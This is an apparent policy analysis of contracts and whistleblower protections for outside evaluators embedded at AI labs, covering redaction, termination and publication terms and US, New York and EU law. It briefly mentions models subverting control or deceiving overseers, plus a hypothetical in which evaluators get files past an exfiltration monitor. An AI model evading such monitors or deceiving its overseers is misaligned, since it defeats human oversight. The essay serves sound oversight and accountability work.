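Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is the hardest for the Forum to answer. An evaluator that fears a lab won't invite it back has a conflict of interest even if it takes no lab money, employs no former lab staff and has no donors who own lab shares. AEF-1 could require evaluators to disclose this, but nearly all of them would write the same sentence, so readers would learn nothing from it.

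Evaluators could somewhat reduce their fear of losing access by working with several labs and doing some research that needs only public models. Labs could reduce it more by guaranteeing access for a fixed number of years or letting an outside body choose the next evaluator. Without one of these protections, even an evaluator that needs no money from labs would have to stay on good terms with the companies it tests.

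## Contract terms that let evaluators publish unwelcome findings

A contract can protect an evaluator's access to a lab's models, and it also determines how much of the findings the public can read. Labs rarely forbid publishing unfavorable findings outright, and they don't need to, because several ordinary-looking clauses can have the same effect.

### How ordinary clauses stop bad news

A lab can avoid unwelcome findings without censoring anyone by choosing what the evaluator tests. If it suspects that its internal coding agents misbehave, it can ask the evaluator to test the public chatbot instead. It can also limit access, since an evaluator who sees only 200 transcripts chosen by the lab can report only on those. The right to request more access is useful even if the lab may refuse, provided the evaluator can publish the refusal.

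A contract's default when the lab does not respond can determine whether a report is published. Under the written-approval rule in OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts, the company could have blocked a report by not responding. In practice, it reviewed METR's and Apollo's work for confidentiality and accuracy, then let them publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had a similar default, because the participating companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. When a contract instead gives the lab 21 days to request redactions, the evaluator can publish if the lab misses the deadline.

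OpenAI's excerpts also classed the contract's terms as confidential. An evaluator that signed such a clause would struggle to tell readers what the contract had barred it from publishing.

Labs often want time to fix a flaw before anyone reads about it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) lists allowing this time among the principles OpenAI wants assessors to follow. As with any coordinated disclosure, the wait needs a limit. Four 30-day extensions would delay publication by four months, the full length of Apollo's placement at OpenAI.

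Termination and liability clauses can affect a report before anyone has written it. Many commercial contracts let either side leave on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so a lab can end the work soon after it starts to produce unwelcome findings. Many also cap damages but exclude breaches of confidence from the cap, and those are the claims an evaluator has most reason to fear. An evaluator with a $5 million budget could not survive a $10 million claim, so it might cut an accurate paragraph because of a small chance that the lab would call it confidential.

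Evaluators need contact with the board as well as staff, because the board can overrule managers who want to suppress a result. Without that contact, directors may hear about a failed safeguard only from the executive responsible for it.

### The September 2026 letter

In September 2026 the heads of several labs called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum published an open letter setting out what such arrangements would need to be credible. More than 100 people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and staff of METR and Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity. They asked for five things:

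1. Labs should use independent evaluators, who keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Labs should bring in several evaluators with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the lab's staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms. A lab may redact only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit. Evaluators should also be able to speak to the board without a filter.
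4. Labs should not retaliate against evaluators for reasonable methods, or for discoveries and conclusions that make the lab look bad.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as the lab's own highly privileged staff, including candid one-to-one conversations with employees.

The fourth condition protects evaluators before they have found anything. A lab could not, for instance, dismiss an evaluator for deciding to search agent logs that the lab would rather leave alone. The word "reasonable" will cause arguments, because a lab can always call a test reckless if it slowed a server. The two sides could avoid many of these by listing permitted methods in the contract, with a quick way to add new ones.

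The signatories want "reasonable protections against retaliatory litigation" but don't specify any. No sensible lab would promise never to sue, since an evaluator might leak a model's weights. Under a more realistic clause, the lab would waive all claims over good-faith methods and conclusions and accept a low cap on damages for accidental disclosures, but keep its full rights against anyone who deliberately revealed an agreed secret. If the lab sued and lost, it would also pay the evaluator's legal costs, which could otherwise bankrupt the evaluator.

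Under the same condition, funding should give evaluators confidence that they will survive an unflattering report. Suppose a lab pays an evaluator $600,000 over a year in monthly instalments, and either side can end the contract on 30 days' notice. An evaluator that delivers bad news at the end of the fourth month might receive one more payment and lose the remaining $350,000. If the lab had put the whole sum in escrow, with a third party holding the money and paying it out on schedule, the evaluator would lose nothing.

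Escrow would do little for METR, which accepts free tokens from labs but no payment. A funding guarantee should therefore cover computing as well as cash.

The fourth condition explicitly protects evaluators only against lawsuits and loss of funding. For an evaluator that charges nothing, losing access would probably be worse than losing money. Ending a placement over a critical finding surely counts as retaliation under the letter's general wording, but a contract should say so. The condition also doesn't cover the lab's own employees, who have some reason to be nervous about talking to evaluators after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

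### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The letter is not binding. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR four weeks later, and OpenAI announced four agreements in mid-November. The table compares them and lists terms as "unknown" where the parties' public statements are unclear.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
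| **Questions** | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four areas, all about models subverting control | METR sets priorities within one large training run | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Monitoring and debugging training runs |
| **Access** | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams use | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | Model internals |
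| **Talking to staff** | Anthropic encourages staff to share as they would with colleagues | Approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before talking to others | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Talking to the board** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Can go directly to the board's safety committee | Unknown |
| **Publication** | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | METR publishes | Transluce has editorial control, but cannot publish results on internal-only models | Some findings, as work progresses |
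| **Redaction** | Narrow categories, though wider in METR's first report | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
| **Saying what redaction did** | Yes, and whether it was justified | Yes | Unknown | Yes, if it affected the conclusions | Unknown |
| **Delay** | Unknown | OpenAI can ask; limit unknown | OpenAI can ask; limit unknown | OpenAI can ask; limit unknown | OpenAI can ask; limit unknown |
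| **Length** | Ongoing, with no known minimum | Four months | Unknown | Six weeks, with a follow-up planned | Unknown |
| **Early termination and liability** | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The last row is the most worrying. Transluce published an unusually full account of its terms, but even that doesn't cover whether OpenAI can end the pilot early or what Transluce would owe if it disclosed something by mistake. The contracts may cover both. But the letter's fourth condition is mostly about these terms, and outsiders can't check whether any lab has met it.

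Anthropic's announced terms look better for an evaluator with bad news. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, such as customers' data, privileged legal communications and details of how it builds its models. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

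METR's first big report under the new arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses looser terms, under which Anthropic could redact "any non-public information". That would cover almost everything METR saw. An older agreement may have applied, because METR started the work on 12 August, two months before Anthropic's announcement. Jurkovic and colleagues, whose October review Anthropic could have vetoed, also expected different terms in future. METR's next report should show whether Anthropic keeps to the narrow categories.

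Even with the wider redaction right, METR published conclusions critical of Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its May review of an earlier risk report, METR (2026) said that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. So there is fairly good evidence that Anthropic lets evaluators publish critical judgements, but weaker evidence that readers get to see the basis for them.

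The harshest OpenAI term that Transluce describes is the ban on publishing results about internal-only models. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its overseers, it could not tell the public until OpenAI released the model, and perhaps not even then. It would still give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. OpenAI also decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for extra access, but Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

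Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule that Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's explanation, quoted by Mowshowitz. The rule helps keep mistakes and rumours out of the report. But it also lets OpenAI keep out a true and embarrassing fact, such as a team having switched off a monitor for a week, by declining to confirm it, unless Apollo can find records of it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

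Apollo Research calls this kind of right "meta-transparency", meaning that it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its own work. It describes OpenAI's agreement to this as an essential part of the pilot. The principle seems good for embedded evaluation in general, because an evaluator can accept a lot of secrecy if readers know where it applies. Apollo Research also publicly rules out accepting work that would misrepresent its results, which should give it grounds to refuse a redaction that reversed the meaning of a finding.

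Goodfire's work is different, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and that seems fair. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not rely on it much as an outside check.

### OpenAI's agreements and Altman's pledge

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and on 12 September Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. By the time the agreements came out, many safety researchers thought Altman had not kept his word. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees.

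Transluce agrees about the gap, saying in its announcement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a weaker commitment, the White House accord on superintelligence, and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

OpenAI's position is that it is giving assessors some of its most sensitive tools and models, and that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet. A cautious pilot is a sensible way to start letting outsiders into a company that has had serious security incidents, but it is not what Altman promised, and OpenAI could have said so. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details. If that visit has the same limits, it will be hard to keep describing them as early problems in a new program.

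Critics could give OpenAI more credit for its escalation clause. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions past its contact at OpenAI to senior executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or go directly to the committee. This may be the best published clause in any of the agreements, because it lets Transluce take bad news to people who can act on it, even if the public never reads the details.

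### Why labs want to keep evidence secret

Labs have three main reasons for removing material. The easiest to accept is protecting customers' data, because an evaluator can nearly always delete a customer's name and files without weakening a finding.

Security is also a good reason to redact findings, but often a temporary one. Anthropic points out that some of its safety information would be useful to malicious actors, and exact instructions for getting past a filter clearly would be. Once the lab has replaced the filter, there is much less reason to hide how the old one failed, so a delay will often work as well as a permanent redaction.

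Trade secrets cause the most trouble because the evidence for a finding can itself be a trade secret. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about fifteen staff interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use to estimate how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Much of that information would be useful to a competitor. METR could publish its estimate, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

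That reason is partly about safety, since METR was investigating the danger of AI progress going too fast, but it is also very convenient for Anthropic. Almost any evidence about how a leading lab works so quickly could help a slower one, so the reason has no obvious limit.

How much readers lose when data is withheld depends on how mature the science is. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, but METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. Different ways of analysing one benchmark gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Because the estimate depends so much on judgement, other experts need the data. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, and that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on opaque judgement.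 Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes.

A UK House of Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report, and Anthropic refused on 4 December. Writing for the company, White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day under the same title. He argued that a reason for not publishing something is not a reason for refusing to share it with a committee in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December.

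Byrne has the stronger argument. Anthropic could fairly worry that every extra copy of the report adds some risk of a leak, but it could let one or two technical advisers read the report in its London office and tell the committee whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. Evaluation contracts could provide for such readers from the start.

### A failed safeguard and a month left on the contract

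Suppose an evaluator tests a monitor that should stop a lab's AI agents from sending company files to outside servers, and gets files past it in 28 of 80 attempts. The evaluator sends the lab a draft report on 1 March. The lab replies that the failure rate, the method and the monitor's design are confidential. The contract ends on 31 March.

Under a weak contract that requires the lab's written approval to publish, the lab can block a report just by waiting. On 31 March the evaluator loses its logins, so it can't repeat the test or answer the lab's objections. If the contract's terms are also confidential, the evaluator can't explain why no report has appeared. One of OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts ended the duty of confidence after two years for anything that wasn't a trade secret, but by then the lab would probably have replaced the monitor. The lab might also tell customers that outside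 experts had tested its safeguards. A contract should bar the lab from making that claim unless the evaluator can publish at least a summary.

Requiring the lab to give a reason for every redaction would help immediately, because its three claims are not equally strong. The method could help an attacker, and the monitor's design may be a trade secret. The lab would find it much harder to explain how a competitor would profit from knowing that 35% of attempts got through. It could say that the number would encourage attackers, which would justify delaying its publication for a few weeks while the lab improves the monitor.

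Evaluators have some practice at judging a lab's reasons for redactions. METR (2025) read Anthropic's report on the risk of its models sabotaging its work, both with and without the redactions, and decided that the stated reasons justified them on balance. METR (2026) reviewed the redactions in a later report against four criteria, starting with their scope. The same approach would work for redactions to an evaluator's own report, although the evaluator would then hardly be neutral.

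If the lab still insists on removing the failure rate, an evaluator with the right to say so can write, "We found a serious weakness in this monitor. The lab removed our measurement of how often it fails, and we do not think it had a good reason." Many readers would imagine something worse than 35%, so the lab might release the number after all. This right does almost no harm to a lab whose redactions are reasonable, and every evaluation contract should include it. METR has this right at Anthropic. Transluce and Apollo have similar rights at OpenAI, though it is less clear whether they can call a redaction unjustified.

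The public can't tell whether the evaluator is right about the redaction, but an outside arbitrator could read the full text and decide. The two sides would need to choose the arbitrator before any dispute, and the contract would need to set deadlines. For example, the lab might have until 11 March to object and the arbitrator until 25 March to rule. If the arbitrator then allowed 30 days for a fix, the evaluator would publish on 24 April, more than three weeks after the contract ended. The evaluator's right to publish must therefore outlast the contract, and its access to the evidence should too.

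Labs will not like letting an arbitrator approve publication, because a secret released by mistake cannot be made confidential again. The contract could limit the arbitrator to approving conclusions, failure rates and short descriptions, and leave decisions about attack instructions and source code to the lab. OpenAI's safety committee already does part of the arbitrator's job for Transluce, though the committee is part of OpenAI, even if it is independent of the company's managers.

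A ban on ending the contract because of a finding does little to protect the evaluator here. It would help if the lab tried to end the contract on 5 March, but the lab can let it expire on 31 March and decline to renew without giving a reason. Even in a longer contract, the evaluator would have trouble proving the lab's motive. The clause would be stronger if the lab had to show an arbitrator a separate reason, such as a security breach, for any termination within six months of a critical report.

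Fixed terms deal with the renewal problem better if they are long and the lab decides well in advance whether to renew. It could decide halfway through, before it sees the main results. Or it could agree to give a year's notice before ending the work, so that an evaluator that publishes something unwelcome knows it can keep working with the lab for another year. A notice period wouldn't answer Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, but it would stop a lab from doing so quickly, and the evaluator could publish several more reports in the meantime. The lab might be stuck for a year with an evaluator that does poor work, but it could reduce that risk by starting with a short trial, as OpenAI has done.

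Under the agreements in the table, the evaluator's freedom to publish would depend heavily on the lab. On Anthropic's announced terms, METR could publish its conclusion and criticise the redactions. Transluce could probably do much the same at OpenAI if the monitor was watching a released model. If the model was internal-only, the 28 successful attempts would be reported to the safety committee but not to the public.

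An evaluator with none of these clauses can still test public models without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several such tests, of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba. But the monitor in this example watches agents inside the lab, where outsiders can't access it on their own. To report on systems like that, an evaluator has to negotiate these clauses before it signs, while the lab still wants the credit for granting access.

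## Whether whistleblower laws cover outside testers

Whistleblower law in the United States mostly doesn't protect outside evaluators, so one with a weak contract usually can't rely on it. California's AI whistleblower law covers certain employees of the labs, the main federal bill would add contractors whom a lab pays directly, and New York's new AI safety law has no whistleblower protection. European law covers many more outside testers, but probably not a student with an ordinary account.

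### What a whistleblower law has to settle

A whistleblower law sets out who is protected, what they may report, whom they may tell, and what remedy they get if someone retaliates against them. Lawyers call a report that meets the first three conditions a protected disclosure. Someone whose report fails any one of them can lose protection. For example, an employee with strong evidence of a danger may be unprotected if she told a journalist instead of a regulator.

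Most of these laws assume that the whistleblower is an employee, because legislators were mainly worried about bosses taking away people's livelihoods. The remedies also come from employment law, so a court can give a worker her job back and make the company pay her lost wages. This does little for outside testers. Anthropic can't sack the staff METR sends to its offices, because METR employs them, but it can cancel their logins. The student with the forgery jailbreak has no job or wages for a court to restore.

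Congress and the courts have expanded whistleblower protection to more workers before. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happened with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at companies listed on the stock market. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many of them because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries' employees in 2010. In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the Act also covers employees of a listed company's contractors.

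*Lawson* is a weaker analogy for the position of AI evaluators than Gitau and colleagues suggest when they call it "directly analogous." The workers in *Lawson* complained about the contractor that employed them, whereas an evaluator's staff mostly need protection from the lab, which is their employer's client.

A bill about federal contractors comes closer to outside testers' situation. It is meant to protect whistleblowers when a federal employee orders a reprisal, according to Congressional Record's *Expanding Whistleblower Protections for Contractors Act of 2026* (2026). A similar rule for AI would stop a lab from telling an evaluator to remove a critical researcher from a project, though the lab could still end the project. The House postponed the bill on 30 November after an objection that too few members were present, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Two New Senators, a Permitting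 Rule, and a Whistleblower Bill* (2026).

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to disparage the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, with nearly $2 million at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage and that the law offered him little help.

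That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained about broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

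An outside tester who finds that a lab's chatbot answers forgery requests in 41 of 50 attempts has probably not found a legal violation, because few laws specify how safe a model has to be. Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, the state's general whistleblower law, protects employees who report violations of law. It would not protect someone who reported only that a lawful product was dangerous.

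There is a decent reason to draw the line there. A judge can decide whether a company broke a rule, but experts disagree about how dangerous a model is. If the law protected every sincere warning, a lab might struggle to dismiss an underperforming researcher who had once called a release reckless. The usual compromise is to protect reports of a "substantial and specific danger". Federal employees have had that protection for decades, so courts have plenty of practice applying the phrase.

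### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and applies to companies that train the largest models. Its whistleblower sections protect a "covered employee", which AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A billing engineer who discovers a safety cover-up doesn't qualify, though section 1102.5 would still protect her if she reported a violation of law.

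A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger to the public that results from a "catastrophic risk". The statute sets that bar very high. A single incident would have to be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. The model would also have to do one of these things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
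- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

An employee may also report a breach of SB 53's other rules, which is probably the more useful category. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and must not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a lab's framework promises a particular test before every release and the lab skips it once, the employee can report this without showing that anyone might die.

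A covered employee can make a protected disclosure to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include outside evaluators, so frankly answering an evaluator's questions is not a protected disclosure, even if the lab invited the evaluator in. This omission looks serious after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

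The remedies are fairly strong. A covered employee can sue and recover her legal fees if she wins. She can also ask for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. The law also handles mixed motives sensibly. Once she shows that her report contributed to the lab's action, the lab must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

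Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) also mentions penalties of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can seek. But the statute imposes those penalties for failures such as not publishing a framework or not reporting an incident, and the penalty clause doesn't list retaliation.

#### How the bill lost contractors

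California came close to covering some outside testers. SB 1047, a broader AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, defined employees to include contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing serious risks. An invited red-teamer could have argued that she was an unpaid adviser under SB 1047, but SB 53 has no such wording.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The California State Assembly warned in an analysis that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on recent amendments. The California Legislature made another large set of changes on 5 September 2025, 24 days before the bill became law. The word "illusion" is about right for outside testers but too strong for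 a lab's safety staff, who gained real rights.

An evaluator's lawyer could still argue that the definition covers outside evaluators' staff. It refers to "an employee responsible for assessing" these risks without specifying whose employee, and METR's staff are employees whose job is to assess such risks. Courts must also construe the Act liberally. However, the Act requires labs to notify covered employees of their rights, both at the lab's own workplaces and when employees join, which suggests that legislators had the lab's own workforce in mind. A court would probably reject the argument, so it would be risky for an evaluator to rely on it.

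Legislators knew about outside evaluators when they wrote SB 53, which makes large labs disclose how far third-party evaluators took part in their risk assessments. It also lets any member of the public report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office "shall" review reports from labs but only "may" review reports from the public. These reports are exempt from public records requests, so a lab can't use such a request to find out what a tester told the state. The whistleblower sections don't apply to a student, so this confidentiality protects her more than they do.

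### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The main federal bill is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that whistleblowers would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law.

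This is much broader than SB 53, since a danger to 20 people could qualify. But Gitau and colleagues would delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which no other federal whistleblower law uses. The phrase would require a whistleblower to show both that the danger was real and that the lab handled it badly, and the lab could call almost any response appropriate. I think they are right, particularly for safety findings, because a lab can nearly always say truthfully that its engineers are looking into it.

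The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors, but its definition of an employer excludes most outside testers. An employer is someone who "pays any compensation to a covered individual" in exchange for work. METR takes no money from Anthropic, and labs pay Apollo itself rather than the people who run its tests. On a plain reading, these labs would not be the employers of the evaluators they host, so the bill would not stop them from retaliating against those evaluators.

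A freelance red-teamer whom a lab pays by the hour would be covered. Bounty programmes are harder to classify. If a $25,000 reward counts as compensation for work, the bill would protect a tester who found a jailbreak and was paid, but not one who spent just as long and earned nothing. The sponsors probably did not intend this. When Senator Coons's office (2025) announced the bill, it quoted one supporter on the firsthand knowledge of "employees in the industry", and the rest of the text is consistent with that focus on employees.

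Protected channels include regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, and people at the employer with authority to deal with the problem, but not the press or the public. A whistleblower would complain to the Labor Department first, and could go to a federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. No contract could waive these rights or force her into arbitration first.

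Gitau and colleagues suggest covering anyone to whom an employer has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also define "employer" to include any organisation that can influence the person's work for the lab through a written contract, whether or not it pays that person. These changes would cover METR's staff at Anthropic and probably most invited testers, but not a student who uses the public website.

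#### Where the bill stands

Senator Chuck Grassley's office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says 22 groups wrote in support of the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. A July 2026 copy of PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* tracker still showed the bill in committee.

The annual defence bill was the better chance because Congress nearly always passes it. Sayidali and colleagues report that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment in June. The Congressional Record (2026) for 24 June lists an amendment from the two senators as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that the Senate could take it up later. By early December, there was no sign that either version had become law. Bills that haven't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have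 to reintroduce them. Dille (2026) notes in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Democrats will have the majority in the new Congress.

The main rival, a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, has its own whistleblower protections. According to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), it would also override state laws on AI model development, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, for three years. If that removed SB 53's whistleblower sections, safety staff in California would be less protected unless the federal replacement were at least as strong. California's general whistleblower law would probably survive, but labs would no longer have to follow the state safety rules that employees can now report them for breaking.

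Other federal proposals put duties on labs but do little for the people who test them. A July bill, drawn from the same draft, proposes audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). A June bill would require labs to report dangerous activity to the Commerce Department within seven days (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). A Democratic draft would make it easier for injured people to sue developers (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Mandatory reports could still slightly reduce the pressure on testers, since a lab gains less from silencing a tester if it has to tell the government anyway. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September 2026 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy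 Roundup*, 2026).

### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, much as SB 53 does, and takes effect in January 2027. An early draft included protections for employees, but legislators removed them before passing the bill.

New York already had a general law that provides much of this protection. Section 740 of its Labor Law protects workers who report a violation of law, or a practice they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to a supervisor or a public body, though they must usually try to alert the employer first. According to Sayidali and colleagues, most states protect only reports of lawbreaking, and New York is the exception.

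Since 2022, New York's section 740 has also covered independent contractors who work in an employer's business and are not employers themselves. A freelance red-teamer in New York who tests a lab's model for a fee has a good claim to protection. It is much less clear that an evaluator's salaried staff could use the law against the lab, since they work for the evaluator. The law does not cover ordinary customers.

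### The EU directive and the AI Act

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive is broader. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including self-employed people, volunteers, unpaid trainees, and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor or supplier. It also protects colleagues who help them report and the organisations they work for. If a lab punished METR because a METR employee had reported a breach, METR itself could have a claim.

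The reprisals the directive forbids include blacklisting, damage to someone's reputation, and early cancellation of a contract for goods or services. So an evaluator whose placement is cancelled doesn't have to argue that she was dismissed. Once the whistleblower shows that she made a report and suffered harm, the company has to prove that it acted for a reason other than the report. She is also not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach of law.

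Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive sometimes protects people who go public. They are protected if they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline, usually three months. They are also protected if they go public without reporting first because they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public interest.

The AI Act extends these protections to reports about breaches of the Act itself from 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025 that accepts anonymous reports. Anyone who reported a breach of the Act during the channel's first eight months lacked the Act's explicit protection against retaliation, though some were already covered because the breach also concerned an area such as product safety or data protection.

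The directive protects reports of conduct that is unlawful or defeats the purpose of a rule, so reports of dangerous but lawful conduct can go unprotected in Europe as well. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A tester who finds that a lab ignored such a risk can often describe the failure as a breach. She would have more trouble making that case about a chatbot that gives one user bad instructions for a forgery.

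An unaffiliated researcher probably falls outside the directive. Its preamble says that ordinary complainants and bystanders don't need protection from retaliation because there is no work-related imbalance of power. That poorly describes a researcher whose thesis depends on an account the lab can close, though it was a reasonable assumption about someone like a neighbour who reports a factory. An academic could argue that testing models is her work and that losing access harms that work, and the directive defines a work-related context loosely enough to make the argument worth trying.

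Geography also limits the directive's protection. Member states put the directive into their own laws, and it is uncertain how far those laws would help an American evaluator working in an American lab's offices. She can report to the AI Office, but there may be no European court that can stop the lab from removing her.

### Rules that protect anyone who reports

Some American rules don't mention employment, so they protect outsiders too. Since 2011, the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 21F-17 has prohibited anyone from acting to impede an individual from telling the commission about a possible violation of securities law. Enforcing a confidentiality agreement, or threatening to, counts as impeding.

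According to Sayidali and colleagues, the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission brought a record number of cases in fiscal year 2024 against companies that impeded whistleblowers. One ended in an $18 million penalty for JPMorgan's securities arm, which had used a contract to keep clients, rather than staff, quiet. The commission also pays rewards to outsiders who bring it useful information.

The rule can help an AI tester only if her finding bears on investors. A lab that raises money by saying its safeguards work, when it knows they don't, may be misleading investors. A tester under a non-disclosure agreement could report that to the commission, and the lab could not lawfully use the agreement to stop her. The rule would not let her publish the same finding, and it doesn't forbid the lab from dropping her from next year's programme.

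Gitau and colleagues want Congress to copy the rule into the AI bill, sensibly reasoning that a broad agreement can silence people even if no court would enforce it. But their draft bars an *employer* from impeding a *covered individual*, whereas the original bars any person from impeding any individual. If Congress also wants to protect outside testers, it should stay closer to the original wording.

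Federal trade secret law has a similar exception. It protects any individual from liability under that law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The exception is a defence against trade secret claims, but it doesn't expressly block a claim for breach of contract.

### Who is covered

The table shows whom each law protects from retaliation by the lab. Contracted and embedded evaluators share a column because none of these laws depends on where the evaluator works.

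| | Unaffiliated researcher | Invited tester | Evaluator's staff | Lab employee | What they may report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53** | No | No | Probably not | Only those who handle critical safety risks | Catastrophic risks; breaches of SB 53 |
| **AI Whistleblower Protection Act** (not passed) | No | If the lab pays them for work | Only if the lab pays them personally | Yes | Breaches of federal law; security lapses; serious dangers the lab mishandles |
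| **RAISE Act** | No | No | No | No | No whistleblower terms |
| **New York Labor Law, section 740** | No | Perhaps, if paid as a contractor | Probably not | Yes | Breaches of law; substantial and specific dangers |
| **EU directive with the AI Act** | Probably not | Probably | Yes, if European law applies | Yes, if European law applies | Breaches of EU law |
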